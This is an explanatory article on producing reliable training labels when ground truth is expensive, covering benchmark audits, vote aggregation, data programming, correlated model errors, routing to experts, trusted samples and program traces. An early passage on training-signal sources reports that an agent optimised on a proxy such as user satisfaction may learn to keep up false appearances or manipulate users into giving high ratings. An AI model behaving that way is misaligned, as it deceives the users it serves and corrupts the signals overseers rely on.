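# Producing reliable training labels when ground truth is costly

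## Labels, ground truth and the cost of checking

Most machine-learning models learn from labels. A label is the answer, score or verdict attached to an input, such as the diagnosis for a scan or the pass or fail result from testing a piece of code. For many of the tasks that developers now give to models, such as writing large programs, proving new theorems and advising on policy, finding out which label is right takes a lot of time or money. Researchers can still produce usable labels by pooling fallible judgements, recording how an answer came about, giving people a model as an assistant, or building hard answers out of easier ones. All of these methods let some errors through, and a model trained on the labels may learn those errors.

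Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone is able to find it. A best-effort label is the label a process produces within a fixed budget of time, money and help, and it may not match the ground truth. The labeller is the person, program or other model that gives the label. A false positive is a wrong answer that the labeller marks as correct, and a false negative is a correct answer that the labeller marks as wrong.

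In supervised learning, the model assigns a probability to each possible label for an input, and training makes the label in the data more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes an attempt and receives a number, the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more frequent. A test program can supply the reward directly because it can run on every attempt. People are too slow to do this, so developers often have them judge a sample of outputs, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements and score the remaining attempts. This allows a few thousand human labels to guide the scoring of many more outputs, but it also spreads the mistakes in those labels. If the people who judged the sample overlooked a fault, nothing in the data trains the reward model to penalise it, including in outputs that no person will read.

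### Where a training signal can come from

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by the source of their training signal. For some tasks the signal is algorithmic, because a program can score the outcome (as in Go) or generate examples of correct behaviour. For others the signal is human, because a person can demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it, as in labelling images. The remaining tasks, such as designing a public transit system, are beyond human scale, because a single person can neither perform them nor understand them well enough to judge attempts. Christiano et al. knew of no general method for these tasks and proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal from answers to easier subquestions.

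Christiano and colleagues point out that developers faced with such a task usually settle for a short-term proxy that correlates with what they want. For example, long-term benefit to society is hard to measure, so they use users' reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure. An agent trained hard on the proxy may then learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

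The algorithmic category is also less secure than the example of Go suggests. Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a computer can check any proof written in it. But the research organisation Epoch AI cautions that this check is only reliable if someone has translated the problem statement into Lean correctly. Otherwise the checker certifies a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that were translated by hand, reviewed, and then repeatedly audited with two frontier models. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In another 7 cases, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false.

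### Why the truth is expensive

Four different costs can stand between a labeller and the truth, and they call for different remedies.

Some labels require expertise that few people have. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a set of medical-score problems in which each label may require a physician to read the patient's notes and exercise clinical judgement. The team could buy more computing as needed, but not more physicians' hours. Physicians did their own calculations for 50 of the 1,047 test problems, with one physician per problem.

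Even a qualified person may need a lot of time. A typical problem in FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems, takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Checking an existing argument can also be slow, particularly when a model wrote it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns that language models make few surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental fault that takes an expert a long time to find. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the mathematicians of First Proof, a project that sets models research problems, told Scientific American that the first round had taught the team how hard it can be to check whether a result is correct (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

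When a label depends on a future outcome, neither a larger budget nor more and faster experts can remove the wait for it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, where each new data point would arrive after a ten-year delay.

Even easy labels can be impractical to produce when a task needs too many of them. The same paper's supervised models needed tens of millions of correct examples on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a small graph. At five minutes per label, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than four centuries to produce ten million. A single item can also be too big to check. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a whole code base written by a model, where a human reader may easily confirm any one bug once someone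 has pointed to it but has no hope of finding them all.

Leike's larger worry is that as AI improves, models will take on harder tasks while people's unaided ability to evaluate them reliably stays roughly the same. If he is right, ground truth will be hard to establish for a growing share of what models do.

### Reference answers under audit

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with reference answers. Some of those answers are wrong, so they aren't a fully reliable standard for checking other labels, though people who quote benchmark scores tend to treat them as ground truth. A 2021 estimate, cited in *Jais 3* (2026), put the average label error rate across ten standard test sets at 3.3% or more. Audits in 2026 found much higher error rates in harder benchmarks.

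SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems drawn from real repairs to open-source software. A submitted patch is labelled by whether it passes a set of tests. To build the benchmark, OpenAI hired software engineers to screen 1,699 problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept the sound ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests or descriptions. The most common flaw, in 35.5%, was a test that required details the problem never mentioned. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't name, so a patch that fixed the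 fault under any other name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the description left out. The audit used AI only to select the problems, based on o3's failures, and people judged them.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited, and comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit covered only problems that a model had failed. This is a good way to catch false negatives, but it was likely to miss problems whose tests are too lenient, because a model tends to pass those.

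OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Models did much more of the checking in this audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. Investigator agents, which could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code, then examined each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. In a parallel review of the same 286, with five engineers per task, the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of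 the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Such tests produce false positives, which are arguably the worse kind of error for training because they reward incorrect work.

A careful estimate of a benchmark's error rate can be far too low, as FrontierMath shows. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a thorough human review would follow. For the corrected version, released on June 12, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. The benchmark had grown since 2024, so the two rates cover somewhat different sets of problems,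 but a gap this large needs another explanation. A plausible one is that reviewers who have less time than a problem takes to solve mostly confirm that the solution looks right. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models' scores rose across the board on the corrected set, while their ranking stayed similar.

A grader can mark a correct answer wrong even when the reference answer is right. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists go through six benchmarks and separate the model's errors from defects in the problem or its solution and from errors by the grader that compares the two answers. One automatic grader gave zero to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference gave the same value as √6P/18. In the three benchmarks built from public sources, 148 of the 152 apparent failures examined (97%) were the fault of the grader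 or the benchmark. The study looked only at questions where every attempt by one strong model had been marked wrong, so this figure is little help in estimating how many wrong answers were marked correct.

### Scattered errors and recurring errors

The harm that labelling errors do in training depends on their pattern as well as their rate. Suppose a labeller marks 1,000 code patches and gets 100 of them wrong. Half the patches are correct and half are faulty, and 100 of the faulty ones crash when the input is empty. If the mistakes fall without pattern, they are random errors. If the labeller's tests never try an empty input, the mistakes all fall on the patches with that bug and are systematic errors.

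| Patches | Wrong labels, random errors | Wrong labels, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 500 correct | about 50 | 0 |
| 400 with other bugs | about 40 | 0 |
| 100 that crash on empty input | about 10 | 100 |

Suppose we train a model to predict whether a patch is correct. For a group of patches that the model cannot distinguish, let q be the share labelled "correct" and p the probability of "correct" that the model assigns. The usual training loss averages −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) over the group, which is lowest when p = q. With random errors, the model therefore learns to assign about 0.9 to correct patches and about 0.1 to faulty ones, including the empty-input group. It is less confident than it should be, but a threshold of one half still classifies every group correctly. With systematic errors, q for the empty-input group is 1, so the model learns to assign those faulty patches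 a probability of 1.

The same applies to rewards. If a fraction e of the verdicts is flipped at random, a correct patch receives an average reward of 1 − e and a faulty one receives e. The difference is 1 − 2e, here 0.8 instead of 1, so training still favours correct patches, but less strongly. Under the systematic errors, a patch that crashes on empty input receives the same reward as a sound one, so training does not favour patches that handle that case.

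More data helps only with the random errors. In a group of 100 patches, the share of flipped labels will typically differ from 10% by about 3 percentage points, and in a group of 1,000 by about 1. Ten times as many patches from the labeller with the blind spot would include 1,000 crashing patches, all wrongly labelled as correct. Testing on held-out patches with labels from the same source does not expose the problem either. A model that judged every patch correctly would agree with 90% of the labels, while one that had the labeller's blind spot but was otherwise right would agree with all of them, so it would score higher.

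Averaging can fail even when errors are random. It needs enough similar cases, and with only three examples of a rare bug, there is a nearly 3% chance that most of their labels are wrong. A large model trained repeatedly on the same data can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

Many of the faults in the audits look systematic. The test that requires the name `get_annotation` rejects every patch that uses another name. Ye and colleagues studied a medical benchmark in which at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to compute. One of its scripts, for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted a value twice, an error that does not cancel out over many patients. To test whether such errors act as "white noise" or push a model in a particular direction, they trained two copies of one model by reinforcement learning, one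 rewarded according to the original labels and the other according to recomputed labels. On 50 problems that physicians had worked out themselves, the copy trained on the original labels scored 38.4% and the other 51.9%. The researchers had picked those problems because the two sets of labels disagreed there, so the gap overstates the average effect. On the 887 test problems with recomputed labels, scored against those labels, the gap was 8.7 points.

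## Combining several fallible judgements into one label

One remedy for an unreliable labeller is to ask several labellers and take the majority answer. How much this helps depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether they make mistakes on the same items.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three reviewers each mark code patches as correct or faulty. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five such reviewers it is right 94.2% of the time, and adding more reviewers brings the error rate as close to zero as the budget allows.

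Now suppose that 10% of the patches have a bug that every reviewer misses, while each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall. Each must then be right on 8 out of 9 of the other patches. A majority of three is right on 96.6% of those, or 86.9% of all patches, and a majority of five is right on 89.0% of all patches. No number of reviewers can pass 90%, because every reviewer mislabels the 10% with the missed bug.

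| | Independent errors | 10% of patches fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer is right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Three reviewers all agree | 52.0% | 73.3% |
| Share of unanimous labels that are wrong | 1.5% | 13.8% |

Labellers can agree because they share a blind spot, though teams often treat agreement as a sign that the labels are good. In this example, the reviewers with the shared blind spot agree more often than those without it, but their unanimous labels are wrong nine times as often.

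A plain vote also counts every reviewer equally, regardless of skill. If one reviewer is right 95% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 81.6% of the time, even with independent errors, because the two weak reviewers can outvote the strong one. A better rule weights each reviewer's vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that reviewer's accuracy. The strong reviewer then has a weight of 2.9 and the others 0.4 each, so the strong reviewer always decides the label. But this rule requires knowing each reviewer's accuracy, and measuring that seems to require the true labels.

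### Estimating reliability without the true labels

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to deal with this problem in patient records, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true response. In their model, each item has an unseen true label, and each labeller has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each label the labeller might assign for each true label. The matrix distinguishes a lenient reviewer, who passes many faulty patches, from a harsh one, who rejects many good ones, although the two may have the same overall accuracy.

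The method has to find the true labels and the confusion matrices together, so it alternates between them. The version in *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues, 2026) starts by assuming that all labels are equally common and all labellers equally reliable, then repeats two steps.

The first step treats the current matrices as correct and calculates the probability of each possible true label for each item. Suppose half of all patches are faulty. Reviewer A is right about 90% of correct patches and 90% of faulty ones. Reviewers B and C each pass 95% of correct patches but also 40% of faulty ones. A now rejects a patch that B and C pass. The probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.090 if the patch is correct and 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if it is faulty. The patch is therefore faulty with probability 0.144 / (0.090 + 0.144), or about 61%, even though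 two of the three reviewers passed it.

The second step treats those probabilities as fractional counts and uses them to re-estimate the matrices and the frequency of each label. The patch above counts as 0.61 of a faulty patch and 0.39 of a correct one. B and C both passed it, so each has 0.61 added to their tally of faulty patches passed. The two steps repeat until the fit to the observed votes stops improving.

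It may seem odd that this can measure anyone's accuracy when no true label ever enters the calculation. The information comes from how often the labellers agree. Take a simpler case in which reviewers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time on both kinds of patch, with independent errors. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of patches. A and C agree on 66%, and B and C on 62%. For each reviewer, let c be twice the accuracy minus one. With independent errors, multiplying two reviewers' values of c gives twice their agreement rate minus one:

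- c(A) × c(B) = 0.48
- c(A) × c(C) = 0.32
- c(B) × c(C) = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c(A)² = 0.64, so c(A) is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The other two accuracies follow in the same way. (The equations also allow c(A) = −0.8, with all three reviewers wrong most of the time. Starting from the assumption that labellers are better than chance steers the method away from that solution.)

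Two reviewers would not be enough, because one agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies. Three are just enough, even when each has separate rates of false positives and false negatives. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, counts seven unknowns in that case (two error rates per reviewer plus the frequency of the condition), and the eight possible vote patterns supply exactly seven independent frequencies.

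Ghosh and colleagues applied the method to AI models labelling images and short videos, with four to seven labellers per dataset. On four datasets it was more accurate than majority vote, by 1.4 to 5.8 percentage points. One of the larger gains, from 85.8% to 91.5%, came on a set of bird photographs where the researchers had added an artificial labeller that was right 60% of the time and made its errors at random. The method should be good at discounting that kind of labeller.

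### Short programs as labellers

Programs can serve as labellers in place of people or large models. In *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016), experts wrote short programs called labelling functions, each of which takes an item and returns one of two labels or abstains. To build a training set for finding statements in the scientific literature that a gene causes a disease, one function might look up the gene and disease in an existing database, and another might check for a telltale phrase between their names. The functions can be crude and cover only some of the items, because the method estimates how reliable each one is.

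In the basic version, function i labels an item with probability β(i) and, when it does, gives the right label with probability α(i). A program searches for the values of α and β that make the observed votes most likely, much as in the Dawid-Skene method, and then computes a probability for each item's label. Suppose three functions are right 90%, 80% and 80% of the time, and the two labels are equally common. The first function votes yes and the others vote no. The weight for yes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, and the weight for no is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, so the probability of yes is 36%. The final model trains on that 36% instead of a flat "no", so items the functions disagreed on influence it less than items they agreed on.

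This approach is appealing because, once an expert has written a few functions, it needs only unlabelled items, which are often plentiful. Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the number of unlabelled items needed grows with the target accuracy at about the same rate as the number of hand-labelled items would. One demanding condition is that the features the final model uses carry no information about the true label beyond what the functions' votes provide.

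Researchers tested data programming on three tasks of extracting relations from text. Earlier systems for the same tasks ran the labelling functions in a fixed order and kept the first label any of them returned. With the same functions and hand-built features, data programming raised the F1 score (a measure that combines the share of reported relations that are real with the share of real relations that are found) by 1.6 to 3.6 points. The largest gain came on a task with only seven functions, which rarely voted on the same item. Outvoting therefore can't explain much of that gain, which probably came from giving less weight to items labelled by an unreliable function.

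A follow-up paper, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), turned the method into a software system. In a user study, subject-matter experts built models 2.8 times faster with it than by hand-labelling, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than ones trained on seven hours of hand labels. In other applications, Snorkel's models came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled sets.

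### When the labellers err together

The Dawid-Skene model and the basic form of data programming both assume conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one labeller's answer gives no information about another's. Labellers can still agree often, because they are often right. The assumption only rules out agreement beyond what their separate accuracies would produce.

When the assumption fails, the method gives too much weight to the wrong labellers. Reviewers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, but suppose B and C learned from the same teacher and now share many mistakes. They agree on 80% of patches instead of 62%, while A's agreement with each of them stays the same. The calculation above now gives c(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60, and the estimated accuracies are 75% for A, 97% for B and 82% for C. A is still the most accurate reviewer but has the lowest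 estimate, and weights based on these estimates let B and C overrule A on the patches that B and C both get wrong.

Torrance found the same pattern in simulations of three or four observers. The method underestimated the error rates of observers whose mistakes were correlated and overestimated those of any independent observers in the group. It also tended to overestimate how common a disease was when fewer than half the people had it. She considered the method most dangerous where a disease is rare and false positives are frequent, as in many screening programmes. She also argued that clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same borderline patients in the same way, which would make their mistakes correlated.

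Data programming partly addresses this by letting users declare links between functions, for instance that two are near-duplicates or that one tends to correct another. The program then estimates how strong each link is. On a task of finding disease names, declaring such links raised F1 by 2.3 points. But users have to suspect a link before they can declare it. And if every function makes the same mistake on the same items, the mistake can't be detected from the votes, because they look identical to unanimous correct votes.

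Developers who want many cheap votes now mostly turn to language models, but a good deal of evidence suggests that these models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to about 14,000 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 60% and 33%. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer. They were also more alike between more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures, so a panel of the best available models may be less diverse than it appears.

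The random baseline somewhat exaggerates the effect, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two people who had never met would choose the same one more often than chance. The reason for the overlap makes little difference to a vote, since the wrong votes concentrate on one option either way.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak members can drag a vote below its best member even when errors are independent, so the majority's lower score alone does not prove that shared errors were to blame. But fifteen independent labellers who were each right only 70% of the time would produce a correct majority 95% of the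 time, so shared errors must account for much of the shortfall unless most of the models were weaker than that. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because fifteen people guessing at random on questions with four options would do as well.

On some questions, adding more voters does not help. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, and each of those questions had ten options. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Audits find many reference answers to be wrong, so the models may have answered a few of these questions correctly.

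In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the same problem at the video platform TikTok, where they label videos that may break the company's rules. For difficult categories, two people used to label each video, and a third broke any tie. TikTok has replaced one of the two with a model. Replacing more of them would save more money, but the team found that a second or third model often gave the same label as the first, which defeats the purpose of a vote. They give no figures for this, but it fits the measurements by Kim and colleagues, and the team had a strong financial reason to want the opposite result.

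### Sending doubtful items to people

If adding more models helps little, the remaining option is to use people's time on the items where it helps most. Routing does this by accepting the cheap labeller's label on some items and sending the rest to a more expensive labeller. The choice usually depends on the cheap labeller's confidence and on disagreement between labellers.

In TikTok's simpler workflow, a model estimates the probability that a video breaks a given rule. If the estimate is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, the system accepts the model's label. Otherwise a person labels the video too. If the person and the model agree, that label stands, and if they disagree, a second person casts the deciding vote. To set the thresholds, Chen and colleagues tried many pairs and looked for the one that let the model label the most videos while keeping overall quality at least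 as high as with people alone. They report that human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions. For suggestive content, the human labels used as the standard had an F1 of only 0.73, so matching their quality still leaves many errors.

The more expensive labeller can also be another model. The same team had a fast classifier label every video and pass the ones it was uncertain about to a slower agent that could consult precedents and zoom in on frames. On suggestive content, the classifier alone reached an F1 of 62.2 out of 100, the agent alone 76.5, and the two together 81.3. The two systems evidently had different weaknesses, which is consistent with how voting works, since a second labeller helps most when it fails on different items.

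Routing by disagreement can't catch errors that all the reviewers share. If the three reviewers in the table make independent errors and an infallible expert settles every patch on which they disagree, the expert sees 48% of the patches and 0.8% of the final labels are wrong. If the reviewers share the blind spot, the expert sees 27% of the patches and 10.1% of the final labels are wrong. The patches with the hidden bug never reach the expert because nobody disagrees about them. Routing by confidence likewise misses errors that the model makes confidently. TikTok therefore also has quality reviewers check a random sample of the labels its system accepted automatically.

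### Partial and quick judgements

Some items are too hard for any one expert, even with good routing. A patient's illness may fall in any of several specialities, and a cardiologist may be able to say only that the heart is not the cause. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use such answers as "complementary labels", each of which rules out one option.

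The method applies to questions with K possible answers and one specialist for each answer. For each question, a randomly chosen specialist says whether the correct answer is the one in their field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary label, which only rules out that answer. If q is the share of complementary labels for which a model's answer differs from the one ruled out, the model's estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

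The formula works because only a wrong answer can match an option that was correctly ruled out, and it does so with probability 1/(K − 1), since the specialist was picked at random. With four options, a model that is right 70% of the time gives a ruled-out answer on a third of the other 30%, or 10% of questions. So q is 0.9, and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

Complementary labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so more are needed. By the formula Yin and colleagues derive, matching the precision of 100 ordinary labels takes about 386 complementary ones in this example, and over 1,200 with ten options. The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If 2% of the complementary labels wrongly rule out the true answer, and the model does as well on those questions as on the rest, its estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 66.4%. Choosing the specialist at random prevents one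 kind of bias, but not the bias introduced by a cardiologist who consistently fails to recognise an unusual form of heart disease.

Time can be as scarce as expertise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked whether many quick judgements could help a model predict a few slow ones (*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, 2018). A person might need hours to fact-check a lecture but could give a first impression in 30 seconds. If first impressions are informative, the model may predict slow judgements better when a fixed budget is split between the two kinds than when it is all spent on slow ones.

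To test this, they collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people judged whether statements such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" were true, without looking anything up. In the other, they judged claims by American politicians and could search the web. Each person gave a probability after 15 seconds in the first task or 30 seconds in the second, and could then revise it twice. The last revision allowed up to three more minutes in the first task and six in the second. Quick answers were often close to 50% and moved away from it with more time.

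The experiment did not settle the question, and the researchers gave two reasons. Slow judgements were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had expected, so a model could learn little about the difference. People's individual habits were also hard to tell apart from noise, perhaps partly because the median participant answered only five questions. The idea remains plausible where quick and slow judgements differ in a regular way. It is riskier for cases like the lecture that sounds convincing but is full of errors, because the quick judgements all err in the same direction and only the slow ones can correct them.

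### What a trusted sample buys

The slow judgements in that design serve as a trusted sample: a small set of items whose labels someone has checked at high cost. Such a sample can correct an average that cheap labels get wrong. Suppose a cheap labeller marks 10,000 patches and passes 7,000 of them, or 70%. Experts then check 200 patches picked at random. They reject 26 that the cheap labeller passed and pass 6 that it rejected. The average correction is (6 − 26) / 200, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is that 60% of the patches are sound. Statisticians call this a prediction-powered estimate:

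estimate = mean of the cheap labels + mean of (expert label − cheap label) on the trusted sample

The experts could also have ignored the cheap labels and reported their own result. They passed 122 of the 200, or 61%, with a margin of error of about 6.8 points at 95% confidence. The prediction-powered estimate has a margin of about 5.4 points, which would take around 300 expert checks to match without the cheap labels. It is more precise because the cheap labels are usually right, so the corrections vary less from patch to patch than the expert labels do. If the cheap labels were nearly random, using them would make the estimate less precise.

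The correction applies to the average and does not identify which of the 7,000 passed patches are faulty, but it can still improve training. The experts rejected 26 of the 142 sampled patches that the cheap labeller had passed, so about 82% of passed patches are sound, and a developer could use 0.82 as their training target instead of 1. If the experts notice that the rejected patches have something in common, such as crashing on empty input, the developer can relabel every patch of that kind, which helps much more.

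A trusted sample can also put an upper bound on an error rate. Suppose experts check 300 random labels and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, if the experts find no errors, 3 divided by the number of labels checked is a good approximation of the upper bound.

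A small audit can miss a substantial error rate. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) built reference answers to test their company's software, which extracts information from clinical trial plans. For each item, a language model chose one of three candidate answers or wrote a new one. Human experts confirmed 35 of the 40 answers in which the model was least confident, and all 24 in a random sample of the rest. Babaeipour and colleagues concluded that the reference answers were about as accurate as fully manual ones. But finding no errors in 24 items is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The experts also reviewed the model's answers instead of producing their own, and seeing an answer first can sway a person's judgement.

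Even a clean audit of 300 items gives little evidence about rare cases. If 1% of patches crash on empty input, a random sample of 300 will contain three on average, and about one sample in twenty will contain none. A developer who suspects a weakness on a particular kind of patch will learn more by sampling those patches separately.

All of these calculations treat the expert's label as the truth. If the experts also never try an empty input, they pass the same patches that crash on one as the cheap labeller does, and the correction for those patches is zero. If such patches make up 5% of the total, the prediction-powered estimate stays near 60% although only 55% of the patches are sound, and checking more patches only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. The audit fails in the same way, because 300 checks without a disagreement show only that the experts would rarely disagree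 with the labels, which can happen even when both are wrong. This may be why the first estimate of FrontierMath's error rate was far too low, and more reviews of the same kind might only have confirmed that estimate. Finding the shared error requires a different kind of check, such as running the patches on real users' inputs or having a second expert solve the problem without seeing the first solution.

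## Using the record of how an answer was reached

Votes and audits compare final answers, so they seldom show why a labeller went wrong. A trace records the steps that led to an answer. People can check each step, and a model can learn from all of them instead of from the answer alone.

The value of a trace depends on whether the recorded steps really produced the answer. With a computer program, they did. *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses a debugging tool that logs each line of a program as it runs, along with the new value of any variable that changes. Those operations are the computation. (The record can still lead to a wrong answer, because a program with a bug leaves an accurate record of a faulty calculation.)

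A language model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to show how the model reached its answer. The model writes the reasoning first, and it can influence the answer, but the network may also arrive at the answer in ways the text doesn't mention. A log of a person's steps is more reliable, but still incomplete. Software can log which notes a physician opened and which numbers they entered, but not why they trusted one reading over another, and the physician may have written their explanation after deciding.

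### Learning a program from its steps

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) introduced the Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI), a neural network that learns from records of one program calling another. Most networks of the time learned algorithms from pairs of inputs and outputs. For the sum 96 + 125, such a pair contains only the question and the answer, 221. In NPI's training record, the program ADD calls ADD1 to add the rightmost column. ADD1 writes a 1 in the output row and calls CARRY, which writes a 1 above the next column. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves every pointer one column to the left, and the cycle repeats.

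At each step, the network receives the name of the current program, its arguments and the digits under the pointers. It predicts which program to call next, with which arguments, and whether the current program has finished. Training minimises the sum of three terms over all steps t:

loss = −Σₜ [log P(next program) + log P(arguments) + log P(stop or continue)]

A neural programmer-interpreter (NPI) trains on traces in which every step has its own label. On arrays of 20 numbers, NPI learned to sort almost perfectly from 8 traces, while a standard network trained on inputs and outputs needed more than 250 examples. This comparison somewhat overstates NPI's advantage, because each trace contains many more labels than an input-output example. The traces follow bubble sort, which sweeps through the array comparing neighbours, so one trace for 20 numbers contains 20 sweeps of 19 comparisons, or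 380 in total, each with a label. But a program generates all of those labels at almost no cost, so their number matters less than it would with human labellers.

NPI also worked better on longer inputs. After training on arrays of up to 20 numbers, it could sort arrays of up to about 60, whereas the standard network failed beyond 25. On longer arrays, NPI's sweeps took the wrong number of steps, which suggests that it failed to keep track of the number of steps.

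In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) attributed failures of this kind to the network's memory. While a program runs, NPI's memory carries over from one step to the next, so a longer array puts the memory into states that never came up in training. But NPI clears its memory at the start of every call, so Cai and colleagues rewrote the traces to have a program handle one small part of the problem and then call itself to handle the rest. ADD, for instance, adds one column and calls ADD again. Each call has a fixed number of steps and begins with an empty memory, however long the numbers are.

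They trained versions of NPI to sort using 100 traces of arrays with only two numbers, then tested each version on 30 random arrays of each length:

| Array length | No recursion | One recursive call | All three recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 23% | 100% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In another of their tasks, ordering the points of a graph, the recursive and non-recursive traces contained the same basic operations in the same order and differed only in how those operations were grouped into calls. After training on a single trace, the network given the recursive version solved every test graph, while the network given the non-recursive version failed on nearly all of them. So an accurate trace can still be a poor training example if its structure encourages the network to rely on something irrelevant, such as the length of the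 input.

Recursion also made it possible to prove that a trained network was correct. Because each call is short, the network can face only a limited number of situations. Cai and colleagues worked out all of them for each task, ran the network on inputs that covered them, and checked that it always took the same next step as the true program. A network that passes this check will handle valid inputs of any length correctly. This guarantee is much stronger than an audit of random labels can give, but it requires an exact definition of the correct program and a manageable number of situations. Cai and colleagues note that the method fails for inputs such as images of handwritten digits, where the number of cases may be infinite.

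Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed another use for such traces. Iterated amplification needs examples of hard tasks split into easier ones, and people write these slowly. Programs already split tasks this way whenever one procedure calls another. Running a program on more inputs takes little effort, and the trace records every intermediate result exactly. They suggested training a model on these splits, then teaching it to produce the result of a long computation in a single step.

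They expected the second part to be difficult because a network only approximates the computation, and its errors usually grow on inputs unlike those in training. They also didn't expect the network to replace the original program, which would normally be faster. They saw the project mainly as a way to study learning from decompositions, and were unsure how much experience with sorting and arithmetic would apply to other tasks.

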